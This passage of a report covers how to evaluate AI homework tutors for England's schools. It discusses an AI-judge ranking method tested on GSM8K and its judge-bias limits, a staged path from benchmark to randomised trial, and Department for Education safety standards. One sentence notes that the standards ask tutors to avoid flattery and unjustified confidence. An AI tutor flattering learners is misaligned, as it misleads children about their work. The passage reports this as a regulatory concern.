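SEAL runs a knockout tournament among the eight answers to each problem. GPT-5.5 first sorts them into rough tiers so that the strongest don't meet in the first round. It then compares two answers at a time on a fixed set of principles, which for GSM8K are correctness, sound reasoning, completeness and clarity. After close matches, it writes more detailed criteria for the next round. The tournament takes about 12 calls to GPT-5.5 per problem, whereas comparing every pair takes 28.

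On GSM8K, SEAL's ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking from comparing every pair, and both put the same model first. Asking GPT-5.5 to rank all eight answers in a single call gave a correlation of 0.81 but put a different model first. With eight models, 0.02 is the smallest possible gap, equivalent to two neighbours swapping places, so SEAL's tournament added little to the overall order on this benchmark.

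The larger problem is that GPT-5.5 also made the full set of comparisons used to check the method's ranking. If its judgments favor a certain style, both rankings will reflect that bias and agree with each other. Chen and colleagues list judge bias among the method's limitations and note that more widely spread scores don't make a ranking valid. A comparison with human graders would be much better evidence.

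SEAL's criteria for GSM8K favour complete solutions with a final answer that is easy to find. Even an accurate SEAL ranking would therefore place full solutions above helpful hints, which is the wrong order for a tutor. The method may suit a teacher choosing a model to write worked examples. For the homework tutor, the schools would need to replace the criteria and compare the AI judge's decisions with those of teachers.

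### From benchmark to trial

Benchmarks can't measure learning because no students take part in them, but a good benchmark can screen out bad AI tutors before schools test them on children. Cheaper and safer tests should come first, and each later test should be designed to resolve a question that the previous one left open.

| Step | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Are the tutor's answers and single replies good enough? | How it behaves in a long conversation |
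| Simulated students | Does it keep giving hints when a student repeatedly demands the answer? | Whether a real child would understand the hints |
| Supervised pilot | Do children use it, what do they send, and how often must an adult correct it? | Whether they learn more than they would have without it |
| Randomised trial | Do its students do better on a later test without AI than students who had the usual help? | Whether the result holds for other schools or a newer version |

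An AI tutor that fails an early step can be dropped with little effort, but passing only qualifies it for the next step. Simulated students, for example, are better for finding bad behaviour than for estimating learning.

The pilot can also improve the benchmark. The schools can use its chats to see how often children send flawed questions, choose the mix accordingly, and collect real mistakes for next year's test.

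A school usually can't complete the last step alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 SD, a simple trial needs about 1,570 students in each group. Adjusting for earlier test scores can reduce that number substantially, but assigning whole classes instead of individual students raises it. A lottery between a few classes can detect a very large benefit or harm, but it will probably miss an effect of the size found in Tennessee.

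If developers replace the underlying model before a trial finishes, repeating the benchmark and a short pilot would show whether the new version is worse at anything those tests measure. If several tutors complete both the benchmark and a trial, researchers can check which of the five scores predicts learning. A score that does not predict learning should not influence what schools buy, even if teachers can grade it reliably.

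### Official standards in England

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards for AI in England's schools and colleges. The department expects suppliers to test their products with a diverse and realistic range of users and to test new versions for safety before release. It also expects them to back any claims about a product with "robust and transparent evidence".

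Several of the standards concern teaching and reflection. By default, products for learners should withhold final answers and full solutions. They should start with hints, ask learners to try the problem themselves, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. They should also tell teachers how often learners ask the AI to do their thinking for them, and avoid flattery and unjustified confidence. Developers should publish a plan for monitoring the effects on children's development, including the outcomes they will measure.

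These rules address real weaknesses, such as GPT-5's tendency to go beyond the current step. But the Department for Education doesn't name a benchmark, pass mark or trial that suppliers must use. A tutor could follow the rules on hints and still misdiagnose a student's mistake. It also isn't yet obvious how the rules apply in every case. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined products and conversations, which the university and the department will use to illustrate the standards.

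In November 2026, the department proposed a certification scheme for educational technology. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the government will run it and may make it compulsory if too few companies take part. Certification will focus on safety requirements. The proposals cover AI tutors and would require companies to design products that minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026). A certificate would therefore be evidence that a tutor meets safety rules, not that students learn more.

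Even the evidence on safety depends on how the government checks it. In written evidence to Parliament, the EDDS Institute argues that documentation-based approaches "do not test whether systems operate safely in real-world conditions", and it calls for independent audits. The institute carries out such audits, so it has an interest in the recommendation, but the point is sound. A supplier's description of how its tutor responds to demands for the answer is much weaker evidence than records of a hundred attempts to get the answer.

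The government plans to study learning separately. Its EdTech Testbeds programme will evaluate how products affect learner outcomes and teachers' workload in real schools, according to a March 2026 ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026). The government also promises "rigorous, real-world trials" of tutoring tools that could support up to 450,000 children on free school meals (*AI Classroom Tutors*). The budget for testing AI and other educational technology in schools is up to £23 million, and the tutors are expected to reach schools from 2027 (*EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*).

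That leaves little time for a year-long trial before the first schools start using AI tutors. Tes reported in December 2026 that researchers consider the evidence base for the tutors "lacking". A separate £2.5 million fund will pay for research into whether pupils are handing over their thinking to AI (Kenney, 2026, *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*). If the tutors arrive before the results, the government could still introduce them school by school in an order chosen by lottery.

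Some critics object to the whole sequence. *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (Downes, 2026) summarises an article in which Ben Williamson argues that England's path from prototype to pilot to national standard leaves little room for public debate about whether schools should have AI tutors at all. Leaton Gray (2026) warns in *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession* that better evidence about interventions doesn't by itself overcome educational disadvantage.

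Trials can compare an AI tutor with other ways of spending the same money, as well as with ordinary lessons, though they can't settle what schools are for. If one group of schools received the tutor and another received the same money to spend on human tutoring, researchers could see which did more for disadvantaged children.
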